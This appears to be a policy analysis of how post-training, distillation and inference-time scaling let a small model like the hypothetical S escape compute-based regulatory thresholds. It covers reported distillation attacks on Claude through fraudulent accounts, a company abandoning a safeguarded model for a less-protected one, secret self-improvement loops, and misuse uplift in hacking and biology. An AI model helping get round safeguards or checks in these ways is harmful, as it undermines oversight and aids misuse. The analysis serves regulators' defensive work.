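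The growth in reinforcement learning compute partly helps a threshold that counts all training compute, because the added training becomes a visible share of the total. R1's reinforcement learning added very little to its total, while Composer 1.5's more than doubled its own. But even that much reinforcement learning would leave S below the European threshold.

### Fine-tuning on a narrow field

Fine-tuning on examples is simpler than reinforcement learning. The model learns to predict the next token, as in pre-training, but on a small collection of text that shows the behaviour the developer wants. If all of that text comes from one field, the model can improve a good deal in that field with very little compute.

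DeepSeek's main fine-tuning set for R1 gives an idea of the cost. It had about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. Running S through a set of that size three times would take:

6 × 32 billion parameters × 4.3 billion tokens × 3 ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP

That is less than 0.1% of S's pre-training compute and far smaller than the 30% error that the European Commission accepts in a developer's estimate, so no threshold based on total compute could detect it. At $2 per chip-hour it would cost less than $10,000, even if the chips ran at 15% of their rated speed. Creating the examples cost DeepSeek about another $10,000. For a narrow field, the main expense may be finding experts to write or check the examples.

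General benchmarks might not detect it either. When DeepSeek first added a small set of conversational examples to its training, the resulting model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored 59.0% on AIME, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. Similarly, a model's average score could stay level or fall while one dangerous skill improved.

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so its developer ought to ask how capable others could make it after release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, to simulate a skilled adversary who could spend millions of dollars on compute but couldn't train such a model from scratch. It compared the results with its closed model o3 and with three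 open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss performed below o3 on average, and OpenAI had already placed o3 below the "High" capability level in its safety framework. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to the decision to release it.

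The result is reassuring about gpt-oss but much less so about fine-tuning in general, because OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning, so it had less left to gain than a rawer model would. OpenAI was also judging its own release, and the team calls its measurements noisy. However, the rival open-weight models did not get the same fine-tuning, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was and so strengthens the reassuring conclusion. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could push the frontier to dangerous levels even if each adds only a little, and that small open-weight models may reach the High level if progress continues.

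### Creating ability or bringing it out

How far post-training can improve a model of fixed size depends on whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only brings out those the model gained in pre-training. Researchers mostly investigate this by giving the model many attempts at each problem. A model's pass@k is the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

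In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them, in one case by about nine points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses can't explain much of this, because the team read the base model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, but somewhat narrows the range of problems it can solve.

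In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 4 billion parameters on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised its score on one attempt from 10.3% to 19.8%, but with 256 attempts the base model scored 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%. They then had the base model write the answers, substituting the trained model's choice only where the two preferred different tokens. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that setting the first two tokens alone can bring a base model close to its trained counterpart.

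At 256 attempts, however, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, more than the trained model alone. Zhang and colleagues don't take this as proof of new reasoning, but it suggests that a trained model's own pass@k can understate what it learned.

Two smaller tests also favour the view that reinforcement learning brings out existing ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a small base model could solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 of the examined problems that it got right only after training. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from post-training, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19, so a planned longer run was cancelled. The author cautions that a different recipe with longer training might do better.

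There is evidence that some reinforcement learning recipes add abilities the base model effectively lacked. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested a 4-billion-parameter model on a family of puzzles and found no full solutions in 128 attempts per puzzle. After reinforcement learning in several stages, the model solved all 100 test puzzles. It may have had a tiny chance of success before training, but with 12,800 failures in a row, that chance would have been too small for any ordinary user to exploit. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) found that reinforcement-trained models could solve some mathematics problems that base models fail even with very many attempts, though the gain was modest.

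*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in a model's training and present by the end. This is weaker evidence, since a new feature doesn't necessarily mean that the model can solve a new kind of problem.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model better at small steps it can already do, which lets it complete long chains of reasoning that the base model could not. For example, if a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it completes the task about 60% of the time. For most purposes that is a new ability, even though the model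 could already do each step some of the time. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that whether reinforcement learning adds a new ability depends on how close the base model already is to succeeding.

If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the base model already has, pre-training sets a ceiling on capability, and a threshold based on pre-training compute is still a sensible way to sort models by their potential. The threshold would have to reflect that ceiling instead of the model's performance at release, and testers could estimate the ceiling by allowing many attempts at each task. If reinforcement learning creates new abilities, no test of the base model can show how capable later versions will be. Reinforcement learning compute then has to count towards the threshold, and a long new round of it should trigger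 new tests even if it barely raises total compute.

On the current evidence, short post-training on small models mostly brings out abilities they already have, while longer or staged post-training can sometimes go beyond those abilities. Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and none is a good guide to training on the scale of Composer 1.5. It would be unwise to treat the abilities a model gains in pre-training as a firm limit on what it can do after post-training.

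Reinforcement learning can make a model more dangerous even if it only makes the model more reliable at things it could already sometimes do. An ability that shows up once in 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt worked. A program can often check whether an attack on a piece of software succeeded, but nobody can easily check 256 laboratory protocols. Raising the success rate to one in two could make the model useful to someone who can't check its answers. S's developer should therefore test the model after reinforcement learning, whatever the base model's results were, and again after any further long round.

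## Tracing what a small model takes from a larger one

S also learned from 100 billion tokens of worked examples that a larger model wrote for it. Fine-tuning on them took less than 1% of S's training compute, but that percentage doesn't measure how much of the larger model's ability S acquired. To find out, a regulator has to compare the two models and trace where the examples came from.

### Copying probabilities and copying answers

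In the older form of distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. At each position in a text, the student's loss is:

loss = −Σ p_teacher(v) × log p_student(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives "enzyme" a probability of 60%, "protein" 30% and "molecule" 10%. From these probabilities, the student learns that "protein" would also have been a reasonable choice, whereas the teacher's finished text would contain only the one word it chose.

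Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the teacher's training compute. More recently, Meta distilled its small and medium-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth.

The other form is ordinary fine-tuning on text the teacher has written. The formula stays the same, except that the token the teacher wrote gets a probability of 100% and every other token gets 0%. Each token carries less information, but the developer needs only the teacher's answers, which anyone with an account can collect. Matching probabilities usually requires the teacher's parameters, so companies mostly do it with their own models or open-weight ones.

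### What R1 passed on to smaller models

DeepSeek also provides the best-documented case of training on a teacher's answers. Along with R1, it released six smaller models that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples generated with R1. The students were existing open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families, and DeepSeek gave them no reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports these scores, where "voting" means taking the most common of many answers:

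| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024 with voting | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 52.7% | 33.8% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 83.3% | 49.1% |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4% | 80.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7% | 80.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 83.3% | 62.1% |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0% | 86.7% | 65.2% |
| Qwen 32B, own reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 60.0% | 55.0% |
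| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 86.7% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 13.4% | 49.9% |

Fine-tuning on a set this small uses too little compute to trigger a threshold, yet the 32-billion-parameter student, the same size as S, scored only seven points below R1 in mathematics. The smallest student beat GPT-4o by almost 20 points on AIME, but GPT-4o did much better in science and scored about twice as high on a programming test.

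DeepSeek also tested whether the 32-billion-parameter model could have reached the same performance without learning from R1. It trained the Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. The resulting model scored almost 26 points lower than the distilled version on AIME, and lower on every other test. This comparison favors distillation because it doesn't count R1's own training. DeepSeek concludes that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

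DeepSeek had earlier tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but their AIME scores didn't improve meaningfully because the models started repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, though perhaps built on a different base, scored 55.5% on AIME. So a disappointing round of reinforcement learning doesn't show that a small model has reached its limit.

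These scores are now almost two years old. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a study for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that newer models tend to score higher than older ones for the same number of tokens. DeepSeek also expected that reinforcement learning would have improved its students substantially. The students' scores are therefore best read as a lower bound on what models of their size can do today.

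### Where students fall short

None of the students matched R1 with a single attempt per problem. With voting, the 70-billion-parameter student matched R1's own voting score, and the 7-billion-parameter student beat R1's single-attempt score. But 64 answers from the smaller student take about 12 times as much compute as one R1 answer of the same length, since R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token.

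Science questions separate the models better because they depend on knowledge as well as reasoning. GPQA Diamond offers four options per question, so guessing gives 25%, and R1 scored 46.5 points above that. The 1.5-billion-parameter student achieved 19% of that margin, the 32-billion one 80% and the 70-billion one 86%. In mathematics, the 32-billion student did slightly better than the 70-billion one. These results fit the idea that a small model can easily learn habits of reasoning from a larger one but lacks the parameters to store as many facts, though the 32-billion and 70-billion students come from different model families and differ in more than size.

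On rare knowledge, Ruiloba Portilla cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that some models are too small to learn rare and complex tasks even from unlimited data. Common tasks use up the model's limited capacity and leave too little for the rest. S could have this problem, because it has only about a fifth of the parameters that would be compute-optimal for its training budget. This is not unusual. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the ratio of models' actual size to their compute-optimal size is multiplied by 0.58 each year, halving roughly every 15 months.

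Estimates of how far this can go differ. The study cites one that puts the critical size at about 30% of the compute-optimal size, and S is already smaller than that. Another team reached 10,000 tokens per parameter, over 20 times S's ratio, without hurting the loss. Both could be right, because loss is an average over all text and rare facts barely affect it.

The evidence on harder and longer tasks is less direct. Ruiloba Portilla compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, which took nine times as much training compute. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark. It also gained about five times as much from extra reasoning on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests tool use. Neither model was distilled from the other, and the comparison uses only two reasoning settings for each, so it is only weak evidence of where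 a distilled model would struggle.

Unfamiliar problems are harder still to judge from published scores, because DeepSeek tested its students in the same fields that R1's training had concentrated on. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a White House memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that distilled products may appear comparable on select benchmarks. A checker can look past those by giving the teacher and the student the same tools and token budget and running both on:

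- public benchmarks;
- problems that experts wrote after both models' training ended;
- questions about obscure facts in the dangerous field;
- tasks that take a skilled person several hours.

If the student is level on the public benchmarks but well behind on the rest, it has mostly learned to handle familiar problems.

The checker also needs enough questions. AIME 2024 has 30 problems. If both models get about three-quarters right, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 30), or about 11 points, so the seven-point gap between R1 and its 32-billion-parameter student could be luck. For a gap of that size to be twice its standard error, the test would need about 300 questions, or somewhat fewer if both models answer the same ones. Even a real gap wouldn't show that the student is safe, because if the teacher is well past the level at which a skill becomes dangerous, a student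 with 80% of its margin may be past it too.

### Training on a rival's model

A company can distil a rival's model by collecting enough of its answers, and in 2026 American companies accused Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to extract results from American models. Mahmood (2026) testified to the same committee that Google and xAI had made similar accusations.

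Anthropic has published the most detail. In February, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In some of DeepSeek's requests, Claude graded answers, as a reward model would. Such grades can improve a student model even if it never trains on text Claude wrote. In June, Anthropic told senators about 28.8 million more exchanges, which it attributed to Alibaba (Reuters, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026).

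By September the list had grown to seven companies. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives counts for five of them. The last column compares each count with the 805,000 examples in the R1 fine-tuning set.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Multiple of the R1 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 188 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 29 |
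| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 15 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 4 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 0.5 |

The multiples are rough because exchanges vary in length and not all of them became training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it already had. Still, nearly every count is larger than the set used to train R1's students. Even the largest would add little to a compute total. If all 151 million exchanges were as long as R1's examples, training S on them once would take 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 5% of its pre-training.

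American agencies support the accusations. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The advisory is less reliable on individual models. Its list of the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which came out months after the original R1. The advisory might be referring to later versions of R1 and V3, but its list can't establish which models DeepSeek used to train the original R1.

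Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters or to the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quote Tian Feng, the former head of a research institute at SenseTime. He calls distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. SenseTime later appeared on Anthropic's September list.

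The Chinese government first responded directly to the accusations in July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the ministry says that the accusations lack any evidence and apply a double standard, since many American companies have distilled Chinese models. It also argues that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. That argument is weak if Anthropic is right that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

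Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic describes how it traced the accounts, mainly through network addresses and the data attached to requests, but it has not released the records. It also has a commercial interest and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China. Still, the accusations are detailed, and several companies and agencies agree on the general picture, so it would be unwise to assume that the compute these models' developers report fully explains their abilities. The evidence that a particular model learned a particular skill from Claude is much weaker.

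Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can help a model gain biological or cyber capabilities even when the training exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. It gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. If the claim holds, a developer can't show that a student model is safe just by showing that its training examples left out biology. Anthropic adds that the teacher's safeguards don't carry over to the student.

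### A model that teaches its successor

A developer can also use a model to train its successor. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this argument in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). A model gives better answers when it reasons for a long time, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, than when it answers immediately. The developer can train a new model to produce those better answers directly. Because the new model starts from a higher level, its own long reasoning produces even better answers, and the developer can repeat the process.

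AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. Its network suggested moves, a search through thousands of continuations improved on them, and the network then trained on the improved choices. Within 72 hours it could beat, by 100 games to none, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, training could no longer bring the network closer to its own search. Its Elo rating was 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with it. At those ratings, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. Training on the search results made the network very strong, but it didn't learn most of the advantage that search gave.

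Ord thinks language models may not follow the same path. The loop might level off quickly, need ever larger models or take years of engineering. Go also has a clear winner, whereas outside mathematics and programming it is often hard to tell which of a model's answers are better. If the loop did work, he thinks AI that transforms society could arrive sooner. A company could also run the loop in secret, improving its internal models many times before releasing one, and outsiders would not know how capable they had become.

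Ord expects the compute used in such a loop to take a model past the European threshold, but a small model could repeat the loop many times before that happens. Suppose S makes 100 attempts at each of a million hard problems, using 10,000 tokens per attempt, and its developer fine-tunes it on the best attempt at each problem. Generating the attempts takes 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP and the fine-tuning takes 1.9 × 10^21. Starting from S's total of 3.5 × 10^24, the developer could do this 98 times before reaching 10^25. The compute total doesn't show whether the tenth round would still improve S.

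Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of the loop in public data and found that the conditions for it exist. Models are getting smaller for their training compute, which makes it cheaper to generate large amounts of text. The cost of reaching a given level of performance on one broad set of benchmarks has fallen about 73-fold a year, or 27-fold using a different average that excludes an outlier. Good reasoning examples are therefore getting much cheaper to make.

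The study does not show that any company is running the loop, and Ruiloba Portilla calls the evidence circumstantial. A company that only wanted to serve its customers cheaply would produce the same trends. Single rounds do happen. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned R1 on selected answers from an earlier stage of its own training. Evidence of a working loop would be a series of versions, each trained on the previous one's best answers, with scores that kept rising at a fixed token budget. Those records are worth requesting because only the developer has them.

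### Asking where a model's abilities came from

The questions for a developer are simple, though the answers may take some checking.

1. Which models taught it? The developer should name every model and version whose output affected the training, including models that graded attempts or wrote problems. It should do the same for any open-weight model it started from. Anthropic says that Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen 3.5, for example. If so, the model that Thomson Reuters built on Qwen3.5-397B may owe something to Claude even if nobody at Thomson Reuters ever used it for training. Some teachers will stay unknown, because text on the web now includes other models' answers. To avoid this problem, DeepSeek repeated a reinforcement learning experiment on a base model from August 2024, before the first reasoning models came out.

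2. How many tokens did the developer take? It should give the number that the teacher generated, the number it kept, and the subjects they covered. It should also state whether it took final answers, full reasoning, probabilities or grades. S's 100 billion tokens are about 23 times the R1 set, enough to expect a strong influence. A much smaller number would not be reassuring, given what R1's students learned from 4.3 billion.

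3. On what terms did it have access? If the teacher is the developer's own model, the developer can hand over its test results. If the developer paid for another company's service, that company's logs can confirm the number of tokens. Purchased transcripts are the hardest to trace. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from data vendors, and Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes this route as harder to stop than direct attacks.

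A teacher model's safeguards also affect which skills a student can pick up. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect answers about cybersecurity from Claude Fable, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another company's model that it judged less protected. A checker should therefore ask which safeguards were active on the teacher when the answers were collected.

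A developer that used a teacher model without permission has a reason to deny it, and resemblance between the two models may not settle whether it did. In July 2025 a group called HonestAGI alleged that Huawei's Pangu Pro model had copied elements of an Alibaba model. Huawei's laboratory replied that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). That phrase most naturally means continuing to train another company's parameters, which is different from training on its model's answers, so a regulator should ask about the two separately.

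The checker must also make sure it is testing the right model. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. If so, a test through either company's online service could have measured Claude instead. Running the downloaded parameters avoids this problem for open-weight models. For closed models, the regulator needs access to the developer's machines or a log of which model answered each request.

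Once the regulator knows S's teacher, it knows which dangers to test S for first. The teacher took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, above the European threshold, so its developer should already have tested it for dangerous capabilities. The regulator can ask for those results and give S the same tests, starting with the ones on which the teacher scored highest.

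## Estimating what more computation at run time adds

Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation all change S's parameters. A user can also get better results from S without changing its parameters, by letting it compute for longer on each task. A total of training compute can't include this computation, because it happens after training ends and each user chooses how much to use.

### Ways to spend computation on an answer

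The simplest way to use more computation at run time is to have the model reason longer before it answers, as R1 does. Scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling adds roughly the same number of points until the score levels off.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord used this pattern to separate the gains from training from the gains from longer answers, which R1's results combine. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was the base model for 3.7. He drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different answer lengths, then measured how far Sonnet 3.5 fell below that line at its own answer length. This gap is what training added at a fixed answer length, and the rest of the improvement came from longer answers.

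On a set of hard mathematics problems, training added 6 points and longer reasoning added 28, or 82% of the gain. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond and 92% on a mock version of AIME. Training taught the model to use up to 30 times as many tokens, so giving the older model more tokens would not necessarily have produced most of the gain. Ord also had only one pair of models to compare.

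Instead of having the model reason for longer, a user can make many separate attempts at the same problem. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using a model with 32 billion parameters, the same size as S. Longer reasoning needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy in mathematics, but taking the most common answer from separate attempts reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster, because the attempts can run at the same time.

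A user who generates many attempts needs a way to choose between them. Besides voting, the user can score all the attempts with a reward model and pick the highest-scoring one, which researchers call best-of-N. A checker, such as a set of software tests, accepts or rejects each attempt separately, so the user can keep generating attempts until one passes.

Search makes these choices before an answer is complete, by scoring partial answers, continuing the promising ones and dropping the rest, much as AlphaGo Zero did with sequences of moves. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested this on mathematics problems, using a reward model to score each step of a solution. The team also trained a model to revise its own answers. Revision worked best on easy questions, where the first attempt was usually close, while hard questions needed a mixture of revisions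 and fresh starts. Choosing the mixture by difficulty matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute. However, the team estimated each question's difficulty from 2,048 attempts and did not count that compute in the comparison.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so:

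chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 2% of single attempts (p = 2%) has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (k = 100), since 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

The formula applies to one problem at a time. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that using a benchmark's average score in it gives too high an answer whenever some problems are harder than others. If S averages 2% because it has a 4% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, 100 attempts at each problem will solve 49% of the benchmark, not the 87% that the formula gives for the average.

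The error can be very large. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of programming-contest problems on one attempt. Using that average as p in the formula predicts 86% after 10,000 attempts, but the model solved only 7.1%. It is better to estimate p for each problem, or to fit a distribution of difficulty, and then average the formula's results.

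Even so, 7.1% is more than 300 times the original score. On SWE-bench Lite, a test of repairing real software, Brown and colleagues raised an open-weight DeepSeek model's score from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. With five attempts, the DeepSeek model also solved more problems than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with one, at less than a third of the price. By contrast, the Pythia models, an older open-weight family, solved none of the contest problems in 10,000 attempts.

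### Recognising the attempt that worked

All of these scores count a problem as solved if any attempt is right. Someone who wants to use the answer also has to know which attempt that was. Software tests and proof checkers can often tell them, but most subjects have nothing similar. When Brown and colleagues gave a small Llama model mathematics problems without a checker, the results diverged sharply:

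| Attempts per problem | At least one right answer | Right answer selected by voting or a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.5% |
| 10,000 | 98.4% | 41.4% |

Voting stops helping because it can only find the answer the model gives most often. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) works through the case of two possible answers. With enough votes, the answer the model gives more than half the time is almost certain to win, even if it is wrong.

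A checker that makes mistakes also limits how accurate a model can become through repeated attempts. Suppose S gives a right answer in 10% of attempts and a wrong answer that fools the checker in 5%. However long the user keeps trying, only 10 in every 15 accepted answers (67%) will be right. A stronger model that is right on 70% of its first attempts will be more accurate than S at any budget.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in two sets of programming problems. They used each set's original tests as the checker, then ran much more thorough tests on the answers that passed. Weaker models more often produced wrong answers that passed the original tests, and some could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts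 was often five or fewer, and for weak models it fell to zero if the penalty was high enough.

These limits matter much more for laboratory work than for hacking, where success is usually easy to see. A hundred attempts could raise a hacker's chance of success from 2% to 87%. But if only 2% of 100 laboratory protocols are good, someone who can't judge them still has a 2% chance of picking a good one. Testing each protocol in a laboratory would take time, materials and skill. A regulator should therefore ask how a misuser would recognise success before assuming that many attempts make S more dangerous.

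### Ord's argument about deployment

The argument that run-time computation undermines training thresholds comes mainly from Toby Ord, who made it first in an essay for Forethought and then in a revised version for the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). He writes that using ten times as much inference compute can improve performance as much as using 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute. A developer or user could therefore make a model below a threshold perform like one above it. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like a 10^27 FLOP model when it uses 10,000 times more inference compute.

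The essay gives a rule of thumb for such cases:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

For Ord's example, this gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or close to 27. By this rule, S would need about 6 times its usual inference compute to close its 3.5-fold gap to the European threshold, and about 160 times to close its 35-fold gap to the American one.

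Ord adds that someone could use 100,000 times the normal amount of compute on a few important problems and run the model normally the rest of the time. Someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon might have only a few such problems. But Ord expects high running costs to make open-weight models and stolen parameters less useful to anyone who wants to use them on a large scale.

His main reservation is that the methods tend to reach a plateau, after which more compute doesn't help. He thought developers were quickly raising the amount of compute they could use before this happens, and cited OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much as the company's smallest reasoning model. Even so, his conclusion softened between February 2025, when he wrote of "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds, and October, when he wrote only that inference scaling would "complicate" it. He notes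 that models with more training compute can use long reasoning too, so the most capable models will probably still be those that use a lot of both training and inference compute.

That answer is good enough for a threshold meant to pick out the strongest models, because their order stays roughly the same, but not for one meant to mark a fixed level of danger. If 10^25 FLOP once marked the point where a model could help with an attack, a smaller model that gains that ability by reasoning for longer is just as much of a problem, even if larger models have become more capable too.

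### Early attempts to measure the exchange

How far a smaller model can catch up depends on the exchange rate between the two kinds of compute. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated it in Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), using results from code generation, mathematics and the board game Hex, among others. They expected the rate to vary with the task:

| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Training compute saved |
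|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or divide into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and cheap failures, such as formal proofs | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The bottom row is the most alarming for a regulator, since Villalobos and Atkinson suggest that hacking might belong there. It is also the least certain, because they had to extend their curve to twice the range of the data, and the gains ran out on an easier mathematics benchmark. They thought that combining methods could reduce training compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but that a third method would usually add little, because methods that work in similar ways overlap.

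They also pointed out that a company serving millions of users has a strong reason to keep inference cheap, but could run a much more capable version of the same model for its own staff or a few customers. Tests of the public version would then understate what the model can do.

A year later, Snell and colleagues compared a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger, giving both the same total compute for training and use. A model with M times the parameters, trained on the same data, costs M times as much to train and M times as much to run. To spend the same total, the smaller model can multiply its inference compute by:

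M + 3 × (M − 1) ÷ R

Here R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its lifetime divided by the number it was trained on. The less people use the model, the more compute is left for each answer. For M = 14, the smaller model can use about 260 times its normal inference compute when R is 0.16, but only 16 times when R is 22.

With light use, the smaller model beat the larger one on easy and medium questions and on some hard ones, but with heavy use the larger model did better on the harder questions. More inference compute barely helped on the hardest questions. Snell's team concluded that pretraining and inference compute are "not 1-to-1" exchangeable.

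The comparison favoured the smaller model because its developers had trained versions of it specially to revise answers and judge steps, while the larger model had to answer once without extra computation. The test also used only school-competition mathematics, chosen because the model probably already had the knowledge it needed. Equal total cost is the right comparison for a company deciding how to spend its money, but not for a misuser, who can download an open-weight model without paying for its training and cares only whether an amount of inference they can afford is enough.

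### The August 2026 analysis

Both studies predate today's reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla repeated the comparison with newer models, combining public test results from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The main charts cover four tests: GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, a test of reasoning over long documents, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many fields.

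For each test, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band. Scores rose with tokens at first, then levelled off or fell. In a second set of charts, Ruiloba Portilla also divided the models by training compute, into bands half an order of magnitude wide. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget.

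The exchange rate comes from the GPQA Diamond chart. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25, but 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is 14.4, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. According to the appendix, the 1.4 comes from the same chart, so 1.2 is probably the correct figure for these two groups. That would mean the smaller models needed fewer extra tokens to match the larger ones than the text suggests.

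These counts are totals for a whole run of the test. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if each run went through them once, the larger models used about 560 tokens per question and the smaller ones about 8,100. Since 560 tokens leave little room for reasoning, the exchange rate may mostly reflect the difference between models that answer quickly and models trained to reason. It is weaker evidence of what happens when a model that already reasons for 10,000 tokens gets ten times more.

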